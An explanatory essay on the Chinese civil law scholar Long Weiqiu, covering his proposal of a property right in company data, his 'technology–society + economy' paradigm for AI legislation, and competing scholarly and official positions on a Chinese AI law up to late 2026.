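# Long Weiqiu on AI legislation, liability and generative AI governance in China

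## Who is Long Weiqiu, and how did a civil law scholar come to write about AI?

Long Weiqiu (龙卫球) is a Chinese scholar of civil law, which covers property, contracts and compensation between private parties. A professor at Beihang University in Beijing, Long was dean of its law school for more than sixteen years. Since 2015 Long has written about digital technology law, first on the data that companies collect and then on artificial intelligence. Long's two main proposals are a new private property right for companies in the data they lawfully process, and an approach to AI legislation called the "technology–society + economy" paradigm, in which the law has both a social and an economic side. Long also writes about who should pay when an intelligent system causes harm.

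China still has no comprehensive AI statute. Its agencies issue rules for particular technologies and services, such as the 2023 measures on generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or code on request). That may change. *中国人工智能立法* (2026), an essay on Chinese AI legislation in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, reports that China has committed to more research on AI legislation and to drafting a law.

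### Career

*知名校友龙卫球莅临南昌大学法学院* (Xiang, 2024), a report on a guest lecture at Nanchang University's law school in the southern province of Jiangxi, describes Long as an alumnus of the school. Long holds a doctorate in law and receives the special allowance that China's central government pays to selected experts. The Finnish China Law Center, which hosted a talk by Long in Helsinki in November 2017, also introduced Long as a Fulbright Scholar, a recipient of the American government's academic exchange grant.

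Beihang, short for Beijing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, is an engineering university that came to law late. Beihang University dates its law department to 1997 and the department's promotion to a school to 2002. The school held a ceremony for a new dean in December 2007, and Long appears with that title in Beihang law school's *新闻动态* (news) pages from 25 December of that year. Long was still dean in May 2024, when Xiang reported on the Nanchang lecture, and then also headed Beihang's institute for advanced study in the humanities and social sciences. By 17 March 2025 the law school was calling Pan Weijiang, a legal theorist, its dean. An undated profile from Beihang's centre for space science education, RCSSTEAP's *Long Weiqiu*, still lists Long as dean, so it evidently predates the change.

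The same profile lists civil and commercial law and space law as Long's research interests. Space law is an unusual field for a civil lawyer but a natural one at Beihang, and Long attended a seminar on space technology and its law within days of becoming dean. In June 2012 Long lectured to officials of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology on the government's duty to act within the law. That same month, according to the law school, the national radio office asked the school to support early research for a statute on radio. None of this was work on AI, but it put Long in contact with officials who run communications and industry several years before Long first wrote about data.

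### The Civil Code and law-making in China

Long came to AI more directly through the Civil Code. The Code, in force since 2021, sets out what private rights people and companies have, what those rights can cover, when a contract binds, and who must compensate whom for harm. Judges start from it in disputes between two companies, or between a patient and a hospital. The legislature passed it in stages, beginning in March 2017 with the General Provisions of the Civil Law, which contain the rules common to the other parts.

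Long followed this work closely. In November 2015 the law school hosted a forum on internet commercial law and the coming code, and in January 2016 it announced the start of a major research project on codification that Long had won from the Supreme People's Court. The Helsinki talk was also about the codification, including the disputes over how to arrange the Code. A month later the school's website listed Long's *《民法总则》的立法意义和创新* (2017), on the significance and innovations of the General Provisions. The listing does not include the text.

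Much in Long's proposals depends on the rank of a legal text. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, or its Standing Committee passes statutes. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, which rank below statutes. Ministries and other agencies issue rules that rank lower again, many of them called "measures". An agency can write and rewrite a measure quickly. Kawashima (2025), *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, a study of how China balanced control and innovation in its generative AI rules, gives an example. In April 2023 the internet regulator published a draft with heavy controls from development through to public service. Three months later seven agencies jointly issued a final text that was much friendlier to innovation.

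An agency cannot use a measure to create a new kind of property, because China's Legislation Law reserves the basic institutions of civil law for statutes. Anyone who wants companies to own data therefore has to persuade the legislature. Angela Huyue Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the generative AI measures and local AI legislation "offer little protective value" to the Chinese public and do more for the industry, by conveying information to it and coordinating those involved. If Zhang is right, someone harmed by an AI service will usually do better to look for a claim in the Civil Code.

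Law professors have several ways of reaching the legislature. They publish commentary on new statutes, which judges and later drafters may read. Officials also consult them, and around New Year 2008 Long attended a meeting of experts on the legislature's next five-year plan. Officials brief professors too. At the founding congress of the China Civil Law Society in 2012, the head of the civil law office in the legislature's drafting commission told the professors about the state of civil legislation.

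Professors also draft whole laws on their own initiative and circulate them. While the Civil Code was being prepared, three teams of scholars produced rival drafts. In Legal Daily (2023), the chief editor of one of them, a "green" draft of 2004, traced what became of its Article 9, under which parties to civil dealings should save resources, protect the environment and respect the rights of other animals. In April 2015 a project group of the China Law Society put a similar article in its own expert draft but left out animal rights. After further changes the rule became Article 9 of the 2017 General Provisions. The editor has an obvious interest in tracing the rule to his own draft, but the claim is more plausible because neither of the other two scholarly drafts had such a rule. The article is a fair example of what professors can expect, since their ideas may become law without the boldest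 parts.

### From the Code to data

Article 127 of the General Provisions left the question of data to other legislation, providing only that where other laws protect data and online virtual property, those laws apply. Ji Hailong (2018), in *数据的私法定位与保护*, an article on the place of data in private law, inferred from this wording that the legislature cared about protecting data but had not decided what data was. Wang Liming, a leading civil law professor who headed one of the three drafting teams, goes further in *数据何以确权* (2023), an article on how to establish rights in data. In Wang's reading, Article 127 confirms that interests in data are a kind of civil right, even though no national statute or administrative regulation had yet defined them.

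In October 2015, at a conference on new models of civil law at National Chengchi University in Taiwan, Long presented a paper proposing that the legislature give companies a new property right in data. An early version of the article came out in the conference volume in Taiwan in 2016. The finished article, *数据新型财产权构建及其体系研究* (on the construction and system of a new property right in data; Long 2017), appeared in the fourth issue of that year's *政法论坛* (Tribune of Political Science and Law). Beihang's website lists only its title. The sequel, *再论企业数据保护的财产权化路径* (Long 2018), returns to the property route to protecting company data and restates the core of the first article. It appeared in the third issue of *东方法学* (Oriental Law), and the text is openly available on the Shanghai Law Society's website. The sequel came out of a major project on the foundations of information law, funded by the National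 Social Science Fund, so data was by then more than a side interest for Long.

In *数据产权的法律表达*, a later article on how the law should express property in data, Liu Wenjie (2023) classes both of Long's articles as supporting a property right. Other scholars would leave data to unfair competition law or contract law.

Understanding the dispute requires the idea of an exclusive right, which its holder can enforce against everyone. The owner of a bicycle, for example, can reclaim it from a thief without having any agreement with the thief. A contractual right can be enforced only against the other party to the contract. Long complains in the 2018 article that contracts give companies only this weaker protection. Even a carefully drafted data contract is no use against an outsider who breaks in or exploits the data unlawfully, and outsiders often do the damage. A property right would protect companies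 against outsiders too. According to Wang, such a right would consist of the power to hold the data, use it, profit from it and dispose of it, together with claims to make an intruder stop, to clear away interference and to remove a danger before it does harm.

Exclusive rights also matter in bankruptcy, because the administrator has to know what the company owns before selling anything to pay the creditors. Ji gives this as one reason for recognising ownership of data files, but would not extend a general exclusive right to the information inside them. Zhao (2024), Long's colleague at Beihang, concludes in *论破产程序中企业数据财产的处理* that several kinds of company data can already count as part of a bankrupt company's estate, partly based on Article 127.

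### From data to AI

One case in Long's 2018 article already involved an AI product. At the end of 2016 Huawei released the Honor Magic, a phone marketed for its artificial intelligence. The phone read its user's chats on WeChat, Tencent's messaging service, and brought up relevant details such as addresses and weather. Tencent objected that Huawei was taking Tencent's data and invading the privacy of WeChat users. Huawei answered that the data belonged to the users, who had given permission. In August 2017 Tencent took the matter to the industry ministry, which investigated, mediated and finally urged companies to manage themselves better and follow the rules on collecting personal information.

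The ministry could stop there, because it wanted orderly conduct in the industry and could press for that without saying whose data it was. A civil lawyer would still have to ask whether the messages belonged to the user, to Tencent, to both or to nobody. There were also the questions of whether the user's consent was enough to let the phone read them or Huawei also needed Tencent's, and whether Huawei, if it had done wrong, owed money to Tencent or the users, or only an apology to the ministry. Long sees the outcome as a sign of a gap in the law, arguing that companies with a serious dispute over data settle privately or go to the authorities because they have no effective legal means of their own.

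The same division runs through Chinese legal writing on AI. Zhang Shouwen (2019), in *人工智能产业发展的经济法规制*, approaches the AI industry as an economic regulator would, arguing that the state should encourage its good effects and restrict or forbid the bad ones. Zhang's instruments are development plans, taxation, finance, competition law and consumer protection, applied differently to different cases. Wang (2018), in *人工智能时代对民法学的新挑战*, written while the Civil Code was still in draft, discusses AI's challenges to civil law. These involve rights of personality such as privacy, the protection of data as property, intellectual property, and liability for harm, all of which concern relations between private parties. The two approaches can coexist, and a consumer law can serve both, but they lead scholars to look for different gaps in the law.

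On liability, the last item on Wang's list, the Civil Code's general rule is that a person pays for harm only if they were at fault, meaning they intended it or were careless. Normally the victim has to prove this. For certain kinds of harm, however, the law imposes liability without fault. A producer whose defective product injures someone must pay even if the producer took every reasonable care, but the victim still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. With AI, the defect can be the hard part to prove. *人工智能致损对传统《侵权责任法》的挑战及立法回应*, an article on AI harm and tort law (the law of compensation for wrongs), accepts that AI is a product and proposes making the designer liable without fault as well. It would also shift the burden of proof over design defects to the defendant, who would have to show that the design was sound.

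Long's main statement on AI law itself is *人工智能立法的“技术—社会+经济”范式* (Long 2019), on the paradigm for AI legislation. Wuhan University's social science journal put it online on 27 December 2019, with an abstract in Chinese and English. Long had been asking who owns a data set, but the abstract goes far beyond data and private rights. It covers the whole body of law on science and technology over the past two or three hundred years and the purposes of that law. Long was now asking what kind of good a technology law should aim at.

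The timing of Long's turn to AI raises the question of whether it was a considered step or a fashionable one. Liu Yanhong (2019), in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判*, attacked the boom in Chinese legal writing on AI as anti-intellectual. In criminal law, Liu's example, publications rose sharply from 2017, perhaps because the government had signalled its interest through the national AI plan. Liu objected that scholars paired AI with law arbitrarily and presented ordinary problems of applying existing rules as new questions of theory. Long's AI article falls within the boom, but the data work does not, since the Taiwan paper dates from 2015 and the problem it addresses, that contracts do not bind outsiders, would exist without AI. Liu's criticism therefore has little force against the data articles. It could still apply to the paradigm if older technology law could handle the problems AI poses for legislators.

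Since then both of Long's subjects have moved closer to official policy. In December 2022 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a policy document, known as the "Data Twenty", that divides property in data into several rights. It guides legislators but does not itself create rights that a court can enforce. Long's Nanchang lecture of May 2024 was largely a commentary on the document, with suggestions for refining it. On AI, scholars have gone back to drafting unofficial statutes. The University of Hong Kong, announcing the seminar *Will the EU's AI Act Have a 'Brussels Effect' on China?* (2024), noted that leading Chinese legal scholars had proposed model AI laws and were asking for comments. That year a Beihang journal ran a symposium on the drafts (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, *人工智能法*, 2024). Long was not among its eight contributors, two of whom came from Beihang.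 The journal's editors wrote that most scholars now wanted China to pass an AI law soon but still disagreed widely about its aims, structure and particular rules.

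## Why does Long think AI needs a new kind of law, and what should it regulate?

Five years before the Beihang symposium, Long argued in the 2019 article on the paradigm for AI legislation that the purpose behind older technology law was inadequate for AI.

### The argument for a new paradigm

A paradigm here is the set of assumptions lawmakers bring to a subject, especially about the purpose of a law on it. In the article's abstract, Long calls the paradigm of existing science and technology law "technology–economy". Lawmakers working within it see a new technology mainly as a source of growth. Long accepts that this approach achieved its aim, stimulating both the use of technology and economic growth for two or three hundred years.

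Long then makes two complaints. The first, which does not depend on AI, is that lawmakers attended only to the economy and neglected the social character of technology. Long blames this neglect for increasingly serious social and technological risks. The second is that AI has a stronger social side than any earlier technology, because of its huge potential for disruption and its cognitive ability. Long argues that its use therefore urgently needs social norms and raises a concern for what he terms "human value" (人的价值性). "Autonomous technology" is among the article's keywords, but autonomy is not a separate part of the argument in the abstract.

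Long does not define human value in the abstract. The term plausibly refers to people's standing when a machine judges them or decides in their place. Steam engines could injure workers, but they did not make decisions about them, such as whether to hire them. If that is what Long means, the argument depends more on AI's cognitive ability than on how disruptive it is, because railways and electricity were disruptive too.

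From these complaints Long concludes that AI law should move to a "technology–society + economy" paradigm, which would keep the economic aim and add a social one. This paradigm has a dual structure, economic and social, and four corresponding principles, which the abstract does not name.

Long's account is too simple as a history of all law touching on technology. Britain restricted child labour in textile mills in 1833, and many countries have long required drug makers to show that a medicine is safe before selling it. The account works better if limited to statutes meant to promote science and technology, such as China's 1993 law on scientific and technological progress. States promoted technology through one set of laws and dealt with its harms through another, often much later. On this reading, Long proposes that AI law should do both from the start.

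Zhang Shouwen reached a similar position in the same year without proposing a new paradigm. In Zhang's account, economic law already has to manage the relations between business and consumers, between distribution and development, and between controlling risk and using information. If economic law can do all this, then "economy" in Long's label refers to a rather narrow kind of economic thinking.

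Liu Yanhong's attack on the boom in AI scholarship is harder for Long to answer. Liu argued that scholars caught up in it had abandoned doctrinal method, the work of establishing what existing rules mean and how they apply. Legal scholars had already been enthusiastic about AI once, in the 1970s and 1980s, but lost interest when no really useful legal programs appeared. Liu's point about method does little to weaken Long's case, because a legislature can't work out what its next statute should be for by interpreting existing rules. But Liu also wanted scholars to start from real problems, and it is fair to ask which problem needs the new paradigm.

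### What should the law regulate?

Around 2020 Long published two more articles on AI legislation. Judging by their titles, *科技法迭代视角下的人工智能立法* places it in the succession of generations of technology law, and *人工智能立法规范对象与规范策略* is about what it should regulate and by which strategies. The 2019 abstract partly answers the question of what to regulate. In it, Long traces the need for social norms to the *application* of AI, which suggests regulating what companies and public bodies do with AI systems rather than the underlying mathematics or the machine as a legal person. On strategy, the abstract contains only the dual structure and its principles, although "AI ethics" is also a keyword.

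The choice of what to regulate largely determines the kind of statute that results. *论人工智能立法的基本路径*, an article on the basic path for AI legislation (2024), comes close to Long's dual structure but develops it differently. It treats AI work as both a specialised science and a tool that changes other activities, and concludes that an AI law should be both a technology law and an application law. As a technology law, it should respect researchers' autonomy, build ethics into research and development, and remove barriers. As an application law, it should give people rights, including new ones, and let different fields rank values differently. It should also provide for regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a product under supervision with some rules relaxed. The law would thus mainly promote AI during research and mainly protect people when AI is in use. This division is useful,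 though it will be hard to maintain for a company that keeps training a model on its users' data.

Mei Xiaying, a law professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, proposes a narrower object of regulation. In *人工智能立法的基本问题*, Mei (2025) would base AI law on deep-learning algorithms and the relation between humans and machines, which Mei thinks evolve together. Deep learning is the technique behind most current AI, in which a program adjusts very large numbers of internal values until its outputs fit its training data. A law tied to one technique is precise but may become outdated. The human–machine relation is closer to Long's concern with human value and should stay relevant longer.

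Long's word "social" also leaves open whether AI law should control content. *论我国人工智能立法的定位* (2024), an article on the positioning of Chinese AI legislation, says China has been regulating AI under two headings, the management of information content and the development of technology and industry. The article rejects the first, arguing that content control is the wrong framework for a productive technology and leads to mismatched rules. Long's abstract does not discuss content, but an official could use the social side of the formula to justify strict control of what a chatbot may write as easily as to justify protection for workers or patients.

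The 2026 essay *中国人工智能立法* also warns that a law built around a list of risks will treat AI as uniform and let "risk anxiety" drive regulation. It traces many of the risks to a mismatch between capability (能) and intelligence (智), and proposes that regulators fit both to the task. This criticism would apply to a social side that only listed dangers.

### An illustration: the hiring algorithm

In a hypothetical case, a company receives 20,000 applications for 200 jobs and buys software to rank them. The software is trained on the company's records of past hires and promotions, and it saves two million yuan a year in recruiters' time. It also marks down applicants with gaps in their employment, many of them women who stopped work to raise children.

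A lawmaker thinking in technology–economy terms would see the software as a productive tool and try to get more companies to use it, perhaps through tax relief, stronger intellectual property for the developer, or the repeal of rules that slow adoption. The lawmaker would leave the rejected women to some other law. Under Long's paradigm, the lawmaker could keep all the support but would also have to consider the applicants. The statute might require the company to test the software for bias before using it, tell applicants that a program ranks them, and have a person reconsider a rejection on request. Long's abstract doesn't list these duties; they are examples of what the social side could contain. If human value means that a person should answer for a decision about another, reconsideration by a person would matter even if the rankings were accurate.

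Liu would probably object that the case needs no new theory. China's Employment Promotion Law has barred employers since 2008 from refusing to hire women because of their sex, whether a manager or a program sorts the applicants. The old rule does cover this discrimination, but the applicant cannot see the ranking, and the company may not know why the software marked her down. Duties that apply before anyone uses the software would help. The legislature could put them in the employment statute as easily as in an AI law, so the example supports new rules more clearly than a new kind of law.

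The case is harder when the two aims conflict. Suppose the only way to remove the bias costs three million yuan a year, more than the software saves. If social aims always come first, the company must pay or go back to human recruiters. If lawmakers weigh the aims against each other, they need to know how much each counts. Long's formula joins the aims with a plus sign and does not rank them, though perhaps the four principles do. The English abstract refers to "the insistence on human value", which sounds like a limit that no saving can override, but the Chinese word translated as "insistence" (关切) is closer to "concern".

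Other scholars face the same difficulty. The opening contribution to the 2024 symposium, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, gives safety and development equal weight and calls them dialectically unified, which amounts to denying that they conflict in the long run. Wang Yi, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, addresses the problem more directly in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026), arguing that AI legislation has been stuck balancing efficiency, safety and innovation, with every gain for one looking like a loss for another. Wang Yi proposes making trustworthiness the core purpose and using it to coordinate the other three. This works where distrust itself hurts business, for instance if good candidates stop applying because they expect an unfair ranking, but otherwise someone still has to decide whether applicants' trust is worth three million yuan.

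Dai Xin, vice-dean of Peking University's law school, makes a more practical suggestion in *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置*, an interview by Chen Lei (2026) for the newspaper Legal Daily. Dai proposes that the statute concentrate on two frameworks. One would direct the whole industry's attention to important social values and interests. The other would settle who has the power to decide each matter and by what procedure. In the hiring case, the labour authorities might set the level of bias that companies must correct, after hearing from employers and applicants. Neither Dai's proposal nor Long's formula, as the abstract states it, specifies the right level, but only Dai's identifies where the parties can go for a decision.

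Legislators settle such conflicts one at a time. In August 2026 the State Council put a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law before the legislature's Standing Committee. People's Daily (2026) reports that the draft would allow a self-driving car on the road only after it has passed a test of compliance with traffic rules and its owner has registered it. The authorities would penalise the manufacturer or importer for traffic offences, and these companies could not exaggerate the car's self-driving functions. The draft would also forbid online platforms to use algorithms to push their workers into breaking traffic rules. The justice minister, He Rong, presented the bill as balancing safety against the growth of the self-driving and electric-bicycle industries, much as Long's paradigm would suggest. But the balance depends on the particular rules, and someone who accepted the general formula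 could have written them differently.

### One AI law or many?

The evidence does not establish that Long supports a comprehensive AI statute. The December 2019 abstract uses the phrase "AI legislation" (人工智能立法) throughout, which in Chinese can mean one law or a body of laws, and contains no argument for or against a single statute. The dual structure would fit either one law with an economic and a social part or a set of laws that each pursue both aims, as the road traffic bill does.

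In *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?*, Zhang Linghan (2024), a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, argues for an AI law with a human-centred design and the promotion of development as its goal. One reason is that countries now compete over rules as well as technology. Zhang Linghan would write the law in the style of "general provisions", like those of the Civil Code, and fill in the regulatory system gradually. General rules could then stay in place while the details change, which is meant to address the objection that nobody knows what AI will look like in five years. Long also wants to combine economic and human aims, but does not say which is the goal.

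Mei thinks the time for a unified AI law has not fully come. Mei argues that legislators have not completed the necessary change in their thinking, and that law can respond to technology only to a limited extent and with delay. A unified law for a new field should also offer something new and systematic. The history of the Civil Code partly supports this view. Its drafters could generalise because China already had separate statutes on contracts, property and torts, and years of judgments under them. AI has a shorter legal record, although Zhang Linghan would answer that drafters can draw on China's experience of regulating the internet.

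In Chen's interview, Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, describes a middle course in which China first makes rules for particular fields and passes a unified law when conditions are ripe. Uses of AI differ so much between industries that a broad statute could end up as empty principles, while court cases and local experiments provide the experience needed to write a good one. Zhi's conditions for a national law are an understanding of how AI develops, how industry uses it and how existing rules work in practice. These are matters of degree, so a cautious legislator could always say that they are not yet met. Requirements for algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment now rest largely on agency rules, and Zhi thinks a higher legal rank would give them more authority and make them easier to enforce.

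Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026) gives another reason for patience. In it, Yao Xu argues for "moving fast in small steps" because the wider implications of something new may take about ten years to appear. *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* finds that regulation of self-driving cars and AI in finance moved from local pilot projects to national standards, which suggests that small steps can lead to national rules. But Wang Yi points out that scattered sector-by-sector rules without a common purpose leave gaps in some places and regulate twice in others, and therefore supports a dedicated AI law. Such gaps would affect someone harmed by a new kind of AI service in a field without its own rules.

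### The scholars' drafts

Some scholars drafted an AI law before the timing question was settled. In 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the State Council announced that it would work towards a draft AI law, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023). That August a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences issued the Model AI Law, available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). It centres on a "negative list" of AI products and services for which companies would need a licence. They would only have to file a record for the rest, and a national AI office would oversee the system. A second version followed.

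A rival group published the Scholars' Draft in March 2024. Its drafters include Zhang Linghan, Zhao Jingwu of Beihang and an engineer from a government-affiliated telecommunications institute, according to the translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues). According to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), the draft covers public and private uses of AI, provides for supervision and penalties, and gives special attention to "critical AI".

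Both drafts deal with the conflict of aims by sorting AI systems, regulating some more strictly and giving the others more freedom. This is more definite than Long's formula, but it shifts the argument to who draws up the list. How the law treated the company with the hiring software would depend almost entirely on whether the list included such software. In October 2026 Caixin, a Chinese news outlet, reported a further proposal from Zhejiang University.

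### Where legislation stood in late 2026

The government has meanwhile committed itself to a comprehensive law but has set no date. In March 2026 He Rong promised faster research on AI legislation and spoke of ensuring both development and security, according to the People's Government of Hunan Province's *China to Accelerate Legislative Research on AI, Low-altitude Economy* (2026). Two plans published on 11 May went further, to different degrees. The State Council's plan, as Chen quotes it, called for accelerating comprehensive legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. Under the Standing Committee's plan, the relevant bodies were to proceed with research and drafting, and deliberation would be scheduled as circumstances allowed.

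The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, has since repeated the commitment twice. On 31 July its spokesman, Jiang Yi, said that it would speed up the AI law while keeping a "dynamic balance" between development and safety, the technology news site TMTPost (2026) reported. Jiang also said that people must direct AI and it must serve them, and promised a response to its effects on employment, according to Now Finance (2026), a Hong Kong site. Much of this resembles Long's abstract, but that is no evidence of Long's influence, because by then nearly everyone who wrote on the subject wanted a balance of this kind.

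On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of department at the commission, described two lines of work, Qin Jianxing of Caixin reported the next day. One is a "basic, comprehensive" AI law. The other is legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, with safety standards and ethical norms for a system's whole life cycle. Officials therefore no longer treat a general law and specific laws as alternatives. Mei's doubts now mainly concern how much the general law can usefully contain.

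Local legislatures are also working on AI legislation. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state news magazine Liaowang, presents their efforts as exploratory steps toward future national rules on AI safety.

A day after Wang Ruomeng spoke, the Standing Committee's leaders met to review the business before its current session. According to Xinhua, the state news agency, this included bills on water, Antarctica and cross-border corruption, and the ratification of an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua did not list the AI law. Bills normally go through three readings in the Standing Committee, so China is unlikely to have an AI law before 2027.

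## Who should hold rights in data, the company or the person it describes?

The data legislation that Wang Ruomeng announced in November 2026 will have to deal with a question Long took up in 2015, which is who should hold rights in the information a company gathers about its customers. Long would give rights both to the company, which has spent money on the information, and to the customers it describes.

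### Why Long finds existing law inadequate

Contracts do not bind outsiders, as Long complains. In the 2018 article, Long accepts that intellectual property and competition law do, but argues that legislators designed them for other problems. Copyright, for example, covers a collection of facts only if someone chose or arranged them in an original way, so a complete list of steel prices may not qualify, however much it cost to compile. Trade secret law does not protect data once it is on a public website.

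Judges have partly filled the gap with Article 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a general clause they can apply when no specific prohibition fits. Long cites two cases that depended on whether the claimant had invested in its data. A Beijing court protected a financial database because its maker had spent heavily on it, and a Shanghai court protected steel prices that a company had put staff, money and time into collecting. Long considers this protection very close to an exclusive property right but still insufficient, because judges applying competition law must keep to its purposes, and the law is a poor fit for cases such as data theft by someone who competes with no one.

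Long describes the use of the general clause as a trend that began in 2017, yet these two cases date from 1997 and 2012. Chinese courts had evidently been protecting investment in data for some time without a property right. Long could reply that large companies still took their disputes outside the courts. In June 2017 the courier SF Express cut off data to Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics company, and the State Post Bureau stepped in.

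### The two stages of data

Long's scheme, proposed in 2017 and summarised a year later, assigns rights in data in two stages. While a user's information is in its original form, the user has a personality right, which protects dignity and privacy, and a property right. Once a company has collected and processed the data, the company has two rights of its own. A "data operating right" entitles it to be in the data business. Most companies would get this right automatically, but those handling financial, medical, judicial or telecoms data would need a licence. A "data asset right" lets the company possess, use, profit from and dispose of its data and exclude others from using it, perhaps for about fifteen years.

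Suppose a running app records the routes of a million people. Each runner has rights in her own record. The company combines the records, removes the names and sells city planners a map of the busiest paths. If a stranger copies the map, the company can sue under its asset right, without needing a contract with the copier or proof of unfair competition.

Long defends the company's share with John Locke's argument that people acquire property in things by working on them. He also argues on economic grounds that companies will lose the will to invest if only individuals have rights. Long thinks earlier proposals ignored this. In 1999 the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig proposed giving individuals property in their own data. Paul Schwartz developed the idea in 2004, adding rights to withdraw and to object when a third party wants to reuse the data. Long thinks the General Data Protection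 Regulation, the EU's main data protection law, in substance puts Schwartz's theory into practice.

Long also argues that one-sided protection fails the people it favours, because companies that need data evade the rules until consent becomes a formality. This is a doubtful argument for a property right. Companies evade consent because data is valuable to them, and a property right would make it more valuable.

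### Why the company's right has limits

Long does not want companies to be free to leave data unused, as owners can with ordinary property, because the same data may also matter to public knowledge, to running a city or to national security. The company's right therefore outwardly resembles private property but includes many duties to others. Where these interests conflict, Long gives information security absolute priority and puts major public interests ahead of a company's profit. This order of priority is clearer than any in the abstract on the later "technology–society + economy" paradigm.

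Users can withdraw consent, correct their information or demand its deletion at any time, so the company never fully controls the data it holds. It may use the data only for the purposes it announced, and it needs fresh permission before passing the data on. It would have to tell the authorities if its data showed signs of an epidemic or a natural disaster. It would also have to let researchers use the data at a reasonable price. Long also borrows the compulsory licence from patent law. Someone who lawfully buys a data set and makes a valuable new one from it would pay the original holder a reasonable price, and the holder would then have no claim to the new set.

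Long does not work out what happens to the map when a runner withdraws her consent. The company must delete her record, but it may not have to redraw the map. Article 4 of the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 later settled part of the question by excluding anonymised information from the law's scope. A line that leaves the same farmhouse at six every morning may well identify someone even without a name, unlike a line along a popular riverside path.

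Long uses Google as an example of data monopoly. Google's patented PageRank algorithm ranks web pages by the links that lead to them. People's searches produce data that Google can use to improve its results, target advertisements and predict the spread of flu, and better results keep people coming back. Patents expire so that competitors can eventually use the invention, but Long argues that Google's accumulated data would preserve its advantage after the patent expired, at the expense of competitors, consumers and the data industry.

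The example is awkward for Long, because a property right in data would add legal protection to an advantage that competitors already find hard to overcome. In response, Long proposes competition rules specifically for data. But the compulsory licence helps only someone who has already bought the data lawfully, so it would not help a competitor to whom Google refused to sell. Long's advice on online shopping makes the difficulty worse. Because small sellers often cannot keep data secure, Long would set a high threshold and concentrate operating rights in large e-commerce companies, with smaller ones paying a reasonable price for access. Yet in the same article, Long criticises Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent for taking a great deal of data and contributing little.

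Developers of self-driving cars need huge amounts of data, both from the cars' own sensors and from outside sources such as the ride-hailing company Didi. Long is more cautious about compulsion here, and thinks the state should encourage companies to share this data but not force them to disclose it.

### Articles 111 and 127

Long finds support for the two-stage scheme in the General Provisions of 2017, which deal with personal information and data in separate articles. Article 111 protects personal information. Anyone who needs another person's information must obtain it lawfully and keep it safe, and must not illegally trade or publish it. Article 127 leaves data to other laws.

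Long looks at the provisions around Article 127 to decide whether it points to a property right. The whole chapter concerns civil rights, so Long infers that data should have the protection of a right or something similar. Articles 113 to 125 cover property in a broad sense, from ownership and contractual claims to intellectual property, inheritance and shares. Article 126 is a catch-all for other civil rights and interests, and Article 128 refers to special protection for groups such as children and disabled people. Article 127, on data, sits between these two, after the property provisions.

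Long admits that the position of Article 127 is ambiguous and resolves this by dividing data into types. In Long's view, company data has become an economic resource and should be property, while public data should come under management rules. But the article mentions only "data" and does not divide it into types. The order of the articles shows at most that the legislature had some civil law protection in mind, so the case for treating company data as property depends on Long's economic argument. Ji Hailong reads the article as leaving the question open, which is closer to its wording.

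The Civil Code later kept both articles and put its detailed rules on personal information in the book on personality rights. This placement fits the personality right Long gives to users, but offers less support for the idea that they also have a property right.

### Sina Weibo v. Maimai

Sina Weibo, a microblogging platform, sued Maimai, a professional networking app, in a case that the Beijing Intellectual Property Court decided on appeal. According to Long, Maimai used a crawler, a program that collects data automatically, to take details of Weibo users' jobs and education without permission from Weibo or the users. Maimai also matched the contacts in its own users' phones to Weibo accounts. The court held that this was unfair competition. It also criticised Weibo for protecting its users poorly, and wrote that platforms should treat the protection of user data as a social responsibility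 as well as a competitive advantage.

Long treats the judgment as another case in which judges relied on the general clause to protect company data. Long also reads it as indirectly protecting users, because the court in effect recognised that Maimai had harmed their right to know what happens to their information and to give or withdraw consent.

However, a weakness of indirect protection is that the users were not the claimants and depended on the platform to sue. A platform that had itself sold the data would have no reason to do so. In another case Long discusses, a user sued Baidu directly for using cookies (small files that record a person's browsing) to show personalised advertisements. Baidu won because the court accepted consent by default, a result Long criticises. The two cases fit poorly with Long's complaint that the law gave strong protection to individuals and neglected companies,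 since the platform won the first case and the user lost the second.

Weibo did not need a property right to win either. *数据确权* (Xiong Bingwan and He Juan, 2023), an article on the reasoning and economics of rights in data, cites the case as one where the court protected a "competitive interest".

### Should company data be property at all?

Yu Bohua, a legal scholar at East China University of Political Science and Law, thinks competitive interest is the right category. In *企业数据财产属性的区分判定* (2024), an article on which company data counts as property, Yu sets three tests for private property. The thing must be separate and useful, someone must have worked on it, and exclusive control of it must benefit society. Yu then distinguishes the content of data from its digital form, and single items from collections.

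Most data fails the first test. A collection of contents does not exist independently of its items, the digital form is neither independent nor useful by itself, and personal data cannot be separated from the person. Single facts count as things, but they fail the last test because one company should not be able to stop everyone else from using them. Yu concludes that only intellectual creations can be a company's private property and that competition law should protect the rest.

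The claim about collections is the easiest to dispute. One day's steel price is worth almost nothing, but ten years of daily prices can be sold, copied and stolen as a unit. Long made a related argument in 2018 that a company's general ability to compete is too abstract to be property, but a data product is specific enough. Yu's claim about facts is stronger. Long also holds that the public must keep its access to information that can circulate in society, so even Long's asset right could not let a company control the fact that steel cost a certain amount on a certain day.

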